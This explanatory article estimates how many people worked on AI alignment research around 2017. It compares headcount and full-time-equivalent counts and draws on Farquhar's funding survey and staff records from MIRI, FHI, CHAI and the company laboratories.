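# How many people worked full-time on AI alignment around 2017

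## The field in 2017 and what it means to count it

AI alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Around 2017 the field had a name, several research agendas and a few serious funders, but so few people worked on it that counting them all looked feasible. Several people tried and got different answers, partly because "how many people work on this?" combines at least four questions, and most published figures answer only some of them.

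Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the first AI safety organisations to the years after 2000, when they had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. The field began to receive mainstream attention after 2013. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, and OpenAI was founded in 2015. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, made AI safety one of its focus areas in 2016, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI alone.

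In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the area, divided it into two parts, a division that affects how people are counted. The first part concerns misalignment, or whether people can build AI systems that reliably do what their operators want. The second concerns strategy, or how governments, companies and other powerful actors will react to advanced AI. Technical AI safety research is mathematical, conceptual or machine-learning research meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It belongs mostly to the first part, and many writers use the term interchangeably with alignment research. Strategy research is the non-technical work on policy, forecasting and governance. Dewey thought that technical research had a natural home in university machine-learning departments but that strategy research had none, which suggests that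 strategists were harder to find and to fund.

### Who was doing the work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on mathematical theory. Its "agent foundations" agenda dealt with how an idealised reasoner should make decisions, model a world that contains the reasoner itself, and hand tasks to other systems it can trust. In 2017 MIRI also took up new research that relied more on programming and began withholding many of its results, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). It withheld them partly because it worried that some findings might speed up the arrival of human-level AI, according to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). Counting alignment researchers by their papers would therefore have missed some of MIRI's work.

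The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at the University of Oxford, had a wider remit. Its update for the second quarter of 2017 listed four research areas: the long-run prospects of humanity, technical AI safety, AI strategy, and risks from dangerous pathogens (FHI, 2017). The technical work included a method for letting a human step in before a learning system does something catastrophic during training. FHI's total staff count would therefore be a poor estimate of how many people there worked on alignment.

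Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it $5,555,550 over five years, as CHAI announced in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). Its researchers worked on machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. CHAI (2020) argued that such machines defer to humans and let people switch them off. Most of this was ordinary university research by professors and their students, with affiliates at other universities.

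DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent, had a team "dedicated to technical AI Safety" (Leike, Martic and Legg, *Learning through human feedback*, 2017). In 2017 the team worked with OpenAI's safety team on teaching a system a goal that nobody has written down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. The system uses those choices to predict what the person would reward, then practises to earn that predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the project as representative of its safety team's work. By September 2018 DeepMind's researchers were dividing technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, a scheme announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018).

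The best-known safety work of the period at Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group, was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 research agenda with co-authors from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, illustrated its problems with a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is quicker, cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, or try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet.

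### Four choices behind every total

**Heads or working time.** A headcount is the number of individual people, whatever share of their time they give to the work. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is a unit of labour equal to one person working full-time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. National statistical offices face the same choice when they measure research in general, and their rulebook is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). It defines the FTE as a ratio:

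FTE = hours actually spent on research ÷ hours normally worked in the same period

Nobody can exceed one FTE in a year, however many posts they hold. The manual recommends collecting both measures, because counting only people whose main job is research understates the effort and counting everyone who does any research overstates it. It also advises statisticians to carefully check anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year.

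Part-time work complicated counts of alignment researchers in 2017. Dewey noted that academic grants often pay for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students. The professor counts as one person but perhaps a fifth of a full-time equivalent (FTE). Read literally, "people who worked full-time on alignment" excludes the professor, and may also exclude the students if they teach or work on other things.

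Adding up organisations' lists can also count the same person more than once. In 2017 Jan Leike worked at DeepMind and was a research associate at FHI, and MIRI (2017) announced Leike as a research advisor. Adding the three organisations' staff pages would count Leike three times. The OECD warns that a summed headcount may count jobs rather than people. Adding FTEs avoids most of this error if we know how each person divided their working week.

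A total might cover only technical research, or it might also include strategy research, outreach and operations staff. The OECD manual separates researchers from technicians and other supporting staff. Under its rules, an accountant who serves one research project counts among research personnel, but the general accounts department does not. This distinction is sensible for a large laboratory but less useful for a small non-profit where one person handles payroll, visas and workshop catering.

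The line between technical and strategy research is blurry too, even within one person's job. FHI listed Owain Evans under AI safety, but that quarter Evans also co-authored a survey of when AI researchers expected various advances, which is forecasting. It listed Toby Ord under macrostrategy and AI strategy, but Ord was also working with DeepMind on AI safety. Counting researchers by FHI's headings would therefore misclassify some of their work.

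**Declared purpose or usefulness.** A count can include people who say they are working on AI safety or people whose work helps with it. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by Sebastian Farquhar, then at FHI, covers only those who "explicitly think they are working on AI safety". Farquhar left out people who studied verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, because the relevance of mainstream computer science is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to get.

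Such a rule excludes adjacent research, which is work on topics such as robustness, interpretability or verification that may help alignment but that people do for other reasons. There was plenty of this work. Olah acknowledged that machine-learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of the problems in Google Brain's agenda. At DeepMind, Pushmeet Kohli saw robustness as part of building AI, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing one, according to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. If he is right, much good safety work will come from people who never call it safety work.

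For some groups, the two rules give nearly the same count. A review for donors, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), judged it unlikely that anyone not motivated by AI safety would produce MIRI's kind of research. But a rule based on usefulness has no obvious limit. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a map of potentially relevant topics made for a conference, includes decision theory, the aggregation of human preferences and infinite ethics. Counting everyone who worked on those topics would include much of academic philosophy. Declared purpose is the more workable rule, though people still disagree about how much it misses.

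"In 2017" can mean on one day in 2017, on average through the year, or at any time during it. The OECD prefers a fixed date for headcounts and warns that totals for a whole year are prone to double counting. The three counts are close in a settled profession but may not be in a young field. MIRI took on new researchers during 2017 while others left, and FHI gained interns that spring. The any-time total includes everyone who worked in the field that year, even people whose time there never overlapped.

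### One group, six answers

An example shows how much these rules can change the count. Suppose everyone agrees that a research group has two full-time technical researchers, four doctoral students who each spend half their time on technical safety research, a full-time policy analyst and a full-time office manager.

| What the counter includes | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical researchers only | 2 | 2 |
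| Technical research, in FTE | 2 + (4 × ½) | 4 |
| Technical and strategy research, in FTE | 2 + 2 + 1 | 5 |
| All staff, in FTE | 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 |
| Technical researchers, by headcount | 2 + 4 | 6 |
| Technical and strategy researchers, by headcount | 2 + 4 + 1 | 7 |
| All staff, by headcount | 2 + 4 + 1 + 1 | 8 |

The largest answer is four times the smallest, though nobody has made a mistake. Two of the counts come to six under different rules. One includes the office manager and counts each student as half a person, while the other leaves out the manager and the analyst and counts each student as a whole person. Two published estimates of a field can likewise agree without measuring the same thing, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems until the rules behind them have been checked.

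The table holds the other two choices fixed, but they also affect the count. If the students arrived on 1 September, technical research would stand at 2 FTE on 30 June and 4 FTE on 31 December, and would average about 2.7 over the year (2 FTE throughout, plus another 2 for four months). If two of the students study robustness because they want better warehouse robots, and don't think of their work as AI safety, counting by declared purpose would exclude them and lower the December figure from 4 FTE to 3, though counting by usefulness might keep them.

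### Why people wanted a number

Donors had the most direct use for a count. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out Open Philanthropy's case for entering the area in 2016 under its three usual tests of importance, tractability and neglectedness. A problem is neglected when it receives few people or resources, and the reasoning was that one more researcher matters more where there are few. Open Philanthropy's staff had tried to map the relevant researchers, funders and institutions before committing. Dewey gave another reason for keeping track. A funder who hopes to influence the distant future cannot repeat the experiment to see which grants worked, but can at least measure the size of a research field in the meantime. Dewey conceded that growing the field might turn out to be the wrong strategy.

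People choosing careers wanted to know which kinds of work needed more people. Farquhar's survey drew attention to the slow growth of strategy work. FHI mentioned the survey alongside a guide to getting into that work, which Miles Brundage, also at FHI, had written for 80,000 Hours.

These readers did not all need the same figure. A donor deciding how much research a grant would add should care about FTE, since five professors who each spend a tenth of their time on alignment add up to half a full-time researcher. A student looking for a supervisor may care more about headcount, because a professor who spends one day a week on alignment can still take on a student. A bare "number of people in AI safety" is not much use to either of them unless whoever produced it also said which people they counted.

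There are five kinds of evidence for the years around 2017. Farquhar's spending survey gives budgets, which can be used to estimate the number of researchers. The organisations left their own records of staff and hiring. Other people compiled lists of named researchers, and some who knew the field well gave only a round figure. Later reconstructions use back-casting, which estimates a past headcount from more recent data by assuming how each organisation grew.

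## The 2017 spending survey and the researchers it implies

Farquhar's spending survey, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, came out on 1 February 2017. It gives a dollar figure for each organisation's safety work from 2014 onwards, and staff numbers for a few of them. Farquhar chose money because it seemed a little more objective than a count of active people and easier to assess, though he granted that the number of people might matter more. To estimate the number of researchers from the survey, we have to convert dollars into people. This is complicated because Farquhar had calculated the companies' dollar figures from numbers of people.

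### What Farquhar counted

A project qualified if it described itself as focused on AI safety or if people in the field told Farquhar that it was. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar estimated the share from their mix of projects. Farquhar excluded near-term AI policy and adjacent research.

Whether the survey counted a university researcher often depended on a grant. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced that the Future of Life Institute had picked 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years, and Farquhar counted the winners who worked on safety. One of them was a Carnegie Mellon project on faster verification of physical systems that AI controls. The survey might well have left out its researchers if somebody else had paid for the same work.

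The sources for the budgets varied widely in quality. MIRI's budget came from its own fundraising post, and FHI's core budget came from a conversation. For the companies, Farquhar talked to some of their researchers and to outsiders, estimated how much time each person spent on safety, and assumed that a full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. A few small entries are guesses. Several insiders, including Andrew Critch of MIRI and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, commented on the work before publication, so they would probably have caught any gross error about the largest groups.

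Farquhar's table gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| All technical | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
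| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | not given |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The technical rows match Farquhar's itemised entries for each project, apart from rounding, but the ethics and outreach labels seem to be swapped. In the itemised entries, the $1.10 million for 2017 belongs to ethics, mostly because Farquhar allowed $0.5 million each for new work at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Farquhar also writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the table shows a 61% rise, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million.

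*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* also gives two totals for 2017, $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million in a chart heading. Most of the gap comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that taught reasoning skills. Farquhar could find no public 2017 budget for it, left it out of the table and assumed $1 million in the charts. Adding that million leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. The higher total also makes growth look faster than it was, because the 2015 figures leave out the Center, which spent $920,000 that year, and the 2016 figures include only a $40,000 grant. Rationality training isn't alignment research, so a count of researchers should start from the $5.66 million for technical work.

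### The staff numbers for the end of 2016

Farquhar named MIRI as the largest technical group, with 7 research fellows at the end of 2016. DeepMind came second with 3 to 4 FTE. OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs", which could mean each lab or the two combined. The four groups add up to 11 to 14 if the figure is for each lab, or 10.5 to 12.5 if it is for both together.

The itemised entries suggest another reading of the range. They list Google Brain with about half a researcher's time, including Chris Olah's, and OpenAI with one person working full-time on safety and another half-time. The low end of the range would then be Google Brain's figure and the high end OpenAI's, for a combined 2 FTE. That brings the total for the four groups to 12 or 13, which is probably what Farquhar meant.

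These numbers are reasonable guesses by Farquhar, who knew many of the people involved. He described the DeepMind figure, a loose estimate based on one established researcher and three new hires, as anecdotal hiring information that the company had not confirmed. The OpenAI entry is phrased as a question. In a field this small, a well-connected person could hardly be off by ten people but could easily be off by two or three, which is half the total for these companies.

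MIRI is much better documented. Farquhar used its September 2016 fundraising post, MIRI (2016), which lists seven technical staff (six research fellows and one assistant research fellow). MIRI also had six research associates and interns, and its executive director did some technical research alongside a mainly administrative job. That makes 14 people, twice Farquhar's number, not counting two more researchers who had agreed to join in the following months.

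### From dollars to researchers

Farquhar estimated the companies' spending by guessing at people's time and multiplying by $300,000 per person. Dividing by the same figure therefore only recovers those guesses, which were 5.3 FTE for 2016 ($1.6 million) and 7 FTE for 2017 ($2.1 million). The increase comes entirely from DeepMind, whose forecast rises by $0.5 million. Farquhar noted that no company had publicly committed to further growth.

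Because of this circularity, evidence about pay can change the $1.6 million figure but not the number of researchers. Farquhar's conversations pointed to about five people, whatever their employers paid them, so if $300,000 each was too low, the companies spent more than $1.6 million on the same five people. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reports that OpenAI spent about $11 million in 2016 and employed 52 people that year. That is roughly $210,000 each, though a full year cost more because some of them joined partway through. Metz also reported that big technology companies offered AI specialists with little or no industry experience between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Dividing the $1.6 million by one of these figures would wrongly suggest anything from about three researchers to nearly eight.

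Published accounts could not have replaced the guesswork. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported that DeepMind spent £104.7 million, or about $137 million, on "staff costs and other related costs" in 2016. The $1.0 million that Farquhar attributed to DeepMind's safety team is less than 1% of that.

For MIRI, a budget of $1.75 million and 7 research fellows gives $250,000 per fellow. That covers the whole institute's spending, including administrators, workshops and research associates, not just a fellow's pay. The ratio looks fairly stable, since MIRI expected to spend $3 million to $4 million a year once it had 13 to 17 technical staff, or about $230,000 each. At $250,000 per researcher, Farquhar's $2.0 million for 2017 would support 8 researchers. MIRI's own estimate for the year went up to $2.2 million, which would support nearly 9. The seven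 staff in September plus the two recruits also make 9.

The non-profit row in Farquhar's table is slightly higher than MIRI's budget because it adds a Future of Life Institute grant of $80,000 to $90,000 a year. MIRI counted the grant as income, so its budget presumably already included whatever the money paid for. Farquhar had warned that his figures might contain some double counting of this kind. The grant is equivalent to a third of a researcher, and the conversion below excludes it.

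Universities are the only part of the field where spending could be used to estimate the number of people without just recovering numbers Farquhar had already put in. The survey gives no cost per academic researcher, so the estimates here assume either $100,000 or $150,000 a year.

They are at least plausible. Most of the university money came from the Future of Life Institute's grants. The institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) says these could pay for students, postdocs, professors' summer salaries and release from teaching, along with some travel and equipment. Overheads were capped at 15%. One small grant gives a rough idea of what a researcher cost. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that AI Impacts, a forecasting project, received $49,310 from the programme and $8,700 from FHI. Together these paid for one part-time researcher from July 2015 until September 2016, with a little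 left over. If part-time meant half-time, a full-time year cost roughly $100,000.

| Part of the field | Assumed cost per FTE | FTE in 2016 | FTE in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $300,000 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| MIRI | $250,000 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Universities, lower cost | $100,000 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| Universities, higher cost | $150,000 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Total with the lower university cost | | 24.5 | 29.8 |
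| Total with the higher university cost | | 20.5 | 24.9 |

The survey therefore implies about 30 full-time technical researchers in 2017 if a university researcher cost $100,000, and about 25 if one cost $150,000. The true range is wider. A graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation has paid $34,000 to the student and another $12,000 to the university. If all the university money had gone to students at $46,000 each, it would have supported 32 of them, and the total would be 47. Professors don't spend grants only on students, but students surely did a good deal of the work, so the total could have been higher than 30.

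### Why the total could be wrong

Most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrived at the end of 2016. If one person had worked there all year and three more had started on 1 December, the team would have had 4 FTE at year-end but averaged only 1.25 over the year. At $300,000 per person, it would have cost about $375,000, well below Farquhar's entry of $1.0 million. The 5.3 FTE for companies in 2016 is therefore closer to a December count, and the average for the year may have been little more than 3. MIRI's average for 2016 and its year-end count should be close, because its research team grew from three people to six in 2015 and then grew more slowly, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017).

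Farquhar counted more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016. That figure is hard to reproduce from the survey's itemised entries, which number 45 under 33 different names. Both counts are a poor guide to the number of researchers, because many of the grants were small. Excluding CHAI, the survey lists 20 technical projects at universities and similar institutes, which spent an average of just under $60,000 each in 2016. The smallest spent about $10,000, enough to fund a tenth of a researcher at $100,000 per researcher.

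Headcount and FTE also differ most for these projects. If each of the 20 had one professor and one student, they would involve 40 people, but their forecast spending for 2017 was about $1 million, enough for 7 to 10 FTE. Someone counting names could therefore reach a far higher total than the survey implies without finding any researchers Farquhar had missed.

**When the grants were spent.** Farquhar assumed that every Future of Life Institute project spent nothing in 2015, 37% of its grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The lag allows for the months money takes to get through a university's bureaucracy. Farquhar acknowledged that this can't be right for every grant. It was clearly wrong for AI Impacts, whose grant was for the year from September 2015, yet the survey carries some of that money into 2017. Tegmark had expected most of the projects to start by September 2015. If many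 did, and spent faster than Farquhar assumed, less money was left to pay people in 2017.

Farquhar made the forecast in January without interviewing the research centres about how fast they could grow, and called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". Technical spending rises by $1.0 million in the forecast. DeepMind adds $0.5 million, CHAI $0.45 million and MIRI $0.25 million, while spending from the Future of Life Institute's grants falls by about $0.2 million. The number of extra researchers therefore depends largely on how quickly two young groups could hire.

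Farquhar forecast that CHAI would spend $0.5 million in 2017, but its Open Philanthropy grant, spread evenly over five years, came to $1.1 million a year. If CHAI had spent at that rate from the start, the same conversion would add four to six researchers to the total. Farquhar's lower figure is more believable for a centre in its first full year, but nobody could have known in January how much it would spend. The forecast also leaves out the next round of Future of Life Institute grants and a centre that the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning.

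Farquhar classified the core budget of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as strategy, although some of its researchers did technical work. The technical grants include a University of Oxford project on inferring human values, which spent about $80,000 in 2016. Most of FHI's other technical work is probably missing from the $5.66 million, and the survey has no figure for it. If that work accounted for a quarter of the $1.3 million that Farquhar forecast for FHI's core budget in 2017, it would add two or three researchers at the university rates.

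Growth is even harder to estimate from these figures than the total. Farquhar warned that spending might overstate the growth of the field, because several key researchers had left non-profits and universities for companies that paid far more. Someone who moved from a lightly funded non-profit post to OpenAI could cost roughly ten times as much without doing ten times the work. But the shift of funding toward universities has a larger effect on the conversion from spending to researchers. Technical spending doubled between 2015 and 2016, while the implied number of researchers rose from about 9 to between 20 and 25, because more than half of the new money went to universities, where a dollar buys more of a person's time. Some of those academics may have been doing much the same research in 2015 without a safety grant, in which case part of the growth was a change in who paid them.

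Most of the money for strategy research went to Oxford, so the university rates are a fair first guess. At those rates, the $2.14 million forecast for 2017 would support between 14 and 21 people, bringing the total for technical and strategy research to between 39 and 51 FTE. Unlike the technical figure alone, this total doesn't depend on whether Farquhar put FHI's technical staff in the right row.

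## What the organisations' own records show

Annual reviews, newsletters and fundraising posts give headcounts directly, whereas the spending survey's dollar figures have to be converted into numbers of people. But most organisations had little reason to publish how many of their staff worked on technical safety. The table covers six well-known groups at three dates, and statements by the groups, their staff and their funders fill only six of its 18 cells.

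| Organisation | End of 2016 | End of 2017 | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (research staff) | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| FHI (technical safety only) | 2–3 | 2–3 | |
| CHAI (Berkeley branch, in FTE) | | | 8–11 |
| DeepMind | | | |
| OpenAI | | | |
| Google Brain | | | |
| Sum of the filled cells | 9–10 | 13–14 | 22–25 |

A blank means there is no known figure from the organisation, its staff or its funders, not that nobody there worked on safety. The filled cells differ in quality. MIRI stated the 7 outright, but the 11 and the 14 had to be calculated. The FHI figures are based on descriptions of each researcher's work. The CHAI figure is one insider's estimate for 2018 as a whole.

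### MIRI's research staff

In October 2016 MIRI reported seven technical research staff, the number Farquhar used, and still had seven in late March 2017, so seven is a safe figure for the end of 2016. MIRI explained that a research fellow held a full-time permanent post, while an assistant fellow had a fixed term of one or two years, much like a postdoc.

MIRI's count of seven staff excludes Nate Soares, the executive director, and Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts on separate funding. MIRI separately listed seven contractors, of whom five were research associates and two were interns. Adding Soares and the contractors to the seven staff would give 15 people. Looser descriptions of MIRI's size already existed. FHI wrote that ten members of MIRI had come to Oxford for a workshop in May 2016, when MIRI had only six research fellows.

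MIRI doesn't seem to have published a total for the end of 2017, but a later post implies one. In its fundraiser two years on, MIRI (2019) reported that it was up eight research staff since the end of 2017, and that a ninth would bring the team to 20 in February 2020. That leaves 11 at the end of 2017. The arrivals and departures that MIRI announced at the time give the same answer:

| Date | Announced changes | Research staff |
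|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | | 7 |
| July 2017 | Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski joined; Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor left | 9 |
| December 2017 | Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton joined as engineers | 11 |
| December 2018 | Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett joined | 14 |

MIRI reported the July changes in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) and the two engineers in that December's fundraiser. There, MIRI (2017) expected that hiring around ten people would "roughly double" its research staff, which also suggests a team of about ten.

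The exact match may be partly luck. MIRI had hired Ryan Carey, its only assistant fellow, to support Taylor's work on its machine-learning agenda. MIRI later wrote that the researchers on that agenda moved on during 2017, and by the third quarter Carey was working on a project with Owain Evans of FHI. If Carey had left MIRI by then, the announcements add up to only 10 people, and the eleventh must be someone MIRI hadn't yet announced.

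Buck Shlegeris may have started in 2017. In September 2018, MIRI (2018) introduced Shlegeris and Weinstein-Raun as its two new full-time research staff, but its list of the people it added in 2018 leaves Shlegeris out. Some announced hires also never show up. For example, MIRI reported in 2016 that Mihály Bárász had signed on to become a full-time researcher, but did not include Bárász among the hires it named in 2017. It seems quite possible that the figure of 11 is off by one in either direction.

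The rise from 7 to 11 also partly reflects a change in who was counted. The 2016 figure covers fellows and assistant fellows, while the later figures cover "research staff", which included software engineers. Without the engineers, Liptrap and Tarleton, MIRI grew from 7 to 9 during 2017, half the apparent increase. The work had changed as well as the label, because MIRI had begun research that needed a lot of programming. A count of people helping to do alignment research should therefore include the engineers, but a comparison with 2016 should note that they were added.

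MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists three additions in 2018, which would bring the total from 11 to 14 if nobody left. On 26 November, MIRI (2018) reported being "up two research staff" on the previous December, and two days later it announced that Kmett had joined. If Shlegeris was not among the 11 and joined in 2018, the total could be 15, unless a departure offset the extra hire.

MIRI's seven full-time researchers did not spend all their time on research. In August 2016, Soares expected to split his time between technical problems and writing about strategy and forecasting (MIRI, 2016). He expected Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the six fellows, to split his between the same problems and explaining alignment theory to readers. In a public question session that October, a member of staff estimated that MIRI spent about six hours on research for every hour of outreach. If that ratio held for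 the seven researchers, they would amount to 6 FTE. But the estimate was a guess about MIRI as a whole, and researchers probably did less outreach than their colleagues.

In the same session MIRI (2016) put the usual working week at 40 to 50 hours, with some people working 60 to 100 in busy periods. Nobody counts as more than one FTE for working extra hours. The 2017 figure of 11, which comes from tallying arrivals and departures, is less clear-cut because it leaves out Soares. According to MIRI's announcement, he handed much of the management to a colleague that spring so that he could do more research.

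Interns make a bigger difference to a headcount than to an FTE count. MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018 for an average of about two and a half months each. They would add nine people to a count of everyone who worked there during the year, but only about 1.9 FTE (9 × 2.5 ÷ 12). Six of them came for a ten-week summer programme, so those six would add little or nothing to a count on 31 December.

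MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017. If its research staff averaged 9 over the year, halfway between 7 and 11, it spent about $230,000 per researcher, including all other expenses. That is close to the $250,000 used to convert the spending survey's figures into people. The survey implied 8 MIRI researchers for 2017, about one below that average and three below the December count. For MIRI at least, spending was a decent guide to average research staff over the year but missed a burst of hiring near the end.

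Funders' write-ups are of limited help because they mostly describe what money could pay for. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI hoped to fund a team of 9 core researchers and 4 to 8 supporting ones with $3 million to $4 million a year. The existing team was about half that size. MIRI did reach 14 research staff in 2018, when it spent just over $3.75 million, so the plan's cost estimate was roughly right. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes the next grant, $3.75 million over three years, as mostly for the salaries of researchers, engineers and support staff, but doesn't give a number for any of them.

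### FHI's technical staff

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported in its *Annual Review 2016* that it had grown by a third to around 24 people, but that total included research associates and support staff. Some of the 24 worked on biotechnology or ethics. Two of the year's hires, Will MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, had come to set up a separate institute for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Counting all 24 as alignment researchers would wrongly make FHI more than three times the size of MIRI.

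The same review describes who did what, which allows a rough count. Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans were publishing technical safety papers. Eric Drexler was working on how AI systems might safely automate AI research, but also helped to run a workshop on a kind of nanotechnology. Anders Sandberg, who worked on many topics, had partly finished a project on whether brain interfaces could help with safety. The review also lists Jan Leike under AI safety, but Leike had moved to DeepMind by the end of the year. That leaves two people clearly working on technical safety, or three with Drexler.

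Little had changed a year later. In its update for the third quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) described the work of each of 17 people. Going by those descriptions, Armstrong and Evans were still the technical researchers. Drexler was preparing documents on both AI safety and strategy. Nine people worked mainly on AI strategy, two on biological risks, and the other three on broader questions about the long-term future or on training researchers. At the end of the year the institute expected to advertise posts in technical AI safety soon, so the team had probably not grown by then.

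These counts of two or three leave out interns and outside collaborators. In that quarter Evans was working with Clare Lyle and Sebastian Schulze on one project, and with an intern, Carey and two other people on another. A count of everyone who contributed to FHI's technical work would come to at least nine people, three times the core team. How much time the other six spent on it is unknown.

The number of people doing strategy research at FHI depends even more on who is counted. A group on the global politics of AI, which FHI's Carrick Flynn had set up with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers at the end of 2016. The volunteers outnumbered the people in FHI's own total, so a count that includes strategy research first needs a rule about volunteers.

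Counting researchers by name gives two or three, the same number as assuming that a quarter of FHI's core budget went on technical work. This suggests that the assumption wasn't far off.

### CHAI's Berkeley branch

CHAI's two earlier cells in the table are blank. Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to CHAI doesn't establish how many researchers it had. Daniel Filan, a doctoral student at CHAI, estimated that its Berkeley branch had the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers in 2018.

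Even as an insider, Filan had trouble being more precise. Students arrived partway through the year, and some interns stayed on. A centre with eight full-time researchers in January and three more from the start of September would have 11 in December but average only 9 over the year. An intern who stays from summer until Christmas does about half a year's research but is still an intern by title. Filan may have known everyone who worked there and still given a range of 8 to 11 because he was unsure how to count some of them.

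Even as a member of a group of about ten, he couldn't narrow its size to within three people, so an outsider's single figure for a similar group deserves at least that much doubt.

The estimate covers only Berkeley. Dewey mentioned in 2017 that CHAI also had branches at other universities. Their professors would mostly add fractions of an FTE to the total.

Counting researchers from grant announcements can also overstate the total, because a funded post may never be filled. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a Berkeley research centre, awarded MIRI $75,000 to work with Stuart Russell and a new Berkeley postdoc on AI systems that accept correction. MIRI couldn't fill the post in time, and the project was cancelled.

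### The company laboratories

The three companies account for nine of the twelve blanks. Dewey praised the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI for working together, but did not give the size of either. In December 2016 MIRI (2016) reported that Leike and Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had joined DeepMind's safety team. This gives a minimum of two people but not the team's full size, so the cell stays empty. Farquhar's survey remains the better guide for that date, with three or four researchers at DeepMind and about two at OpenAI and Google Brain combined.

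Even a published team size would leave out occasional contributors to safety research. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote a paper with FHI's Armstrong on interrupting a learning system without teaching it to resist interruption, and researchers from DeepMind and FHI met every week to discuss technical safety. It is unclear whether everyone in those meetings belonged to the safety team. MIRI also described Murray Shanahan, who was on a conference panel with Krakovna, as a new DeepMind recruit, but did not list Shanahan among those joining the safety team. Counting every contributor, however, would include people who spent most of their time on capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful.

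Some laboratory researchers also did safety work for other organisations. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both at OpenAI by the end of 2016, and Chris Olah of Google Brain. They and a fourth adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, helped to review MIRI's research before the 2016 grant. A count of any company's safety team would not include this work. Google Brain, where Farquhar found only about half a researcher's time, may have had no separate team to report.

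### People with more than one affiliation

Researchers often changed organisations, and often kept a title at the one they had left. FHI's total of around 24 includes research associates, so it may well still include Leike, who had moved to DeepMind. If it does, adding a DeepMind figure for the same date would count him twice.

Armstrong is a harder case because both connections involved research. Armstrong was a research fellow at FHI and a research associate at MIRI, and in August 2016 MIRI listed Armstrong among the people it expected to make progress on its machine-learning agenda. Grace ran AI Impacts, which MIRI housed, and was also an FHI research associate. Adding up everyone connected with MIRI and FHI would count both Armstrong and Grace twice, although Grace worked on forecasting and doesn't belong in a count of technical researchers at either organisation.

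Another problem is that people who changed organisation or role can be counted twice. Carey was one of MIRI's seven at the end of 2016 and one of FHI's collaborators by the autumn of 2017. A count at a fixed date would include Carey only once, but a count of everyone who worked at each organisation during 2017 could include Carey at both. Filan was an FHI intern in 2016 and later a researcher at CHAI. Evan Hubinger was a MIRI intern in 2018 and joined its staff the following year, so adding interns to MIRI's 2018 figure and then adding the new hires of 2019 would count Hubinger twice.

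The sums in the table avoid most of this because they include employees but not associates, advisers or interns at MIRI and FHI. Armstrong therefore appears only under FHI, and Leike would appear only under DeepMind if that cell had a number. The table also omits some people who did real research, such as Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate who published several technical results in these years.

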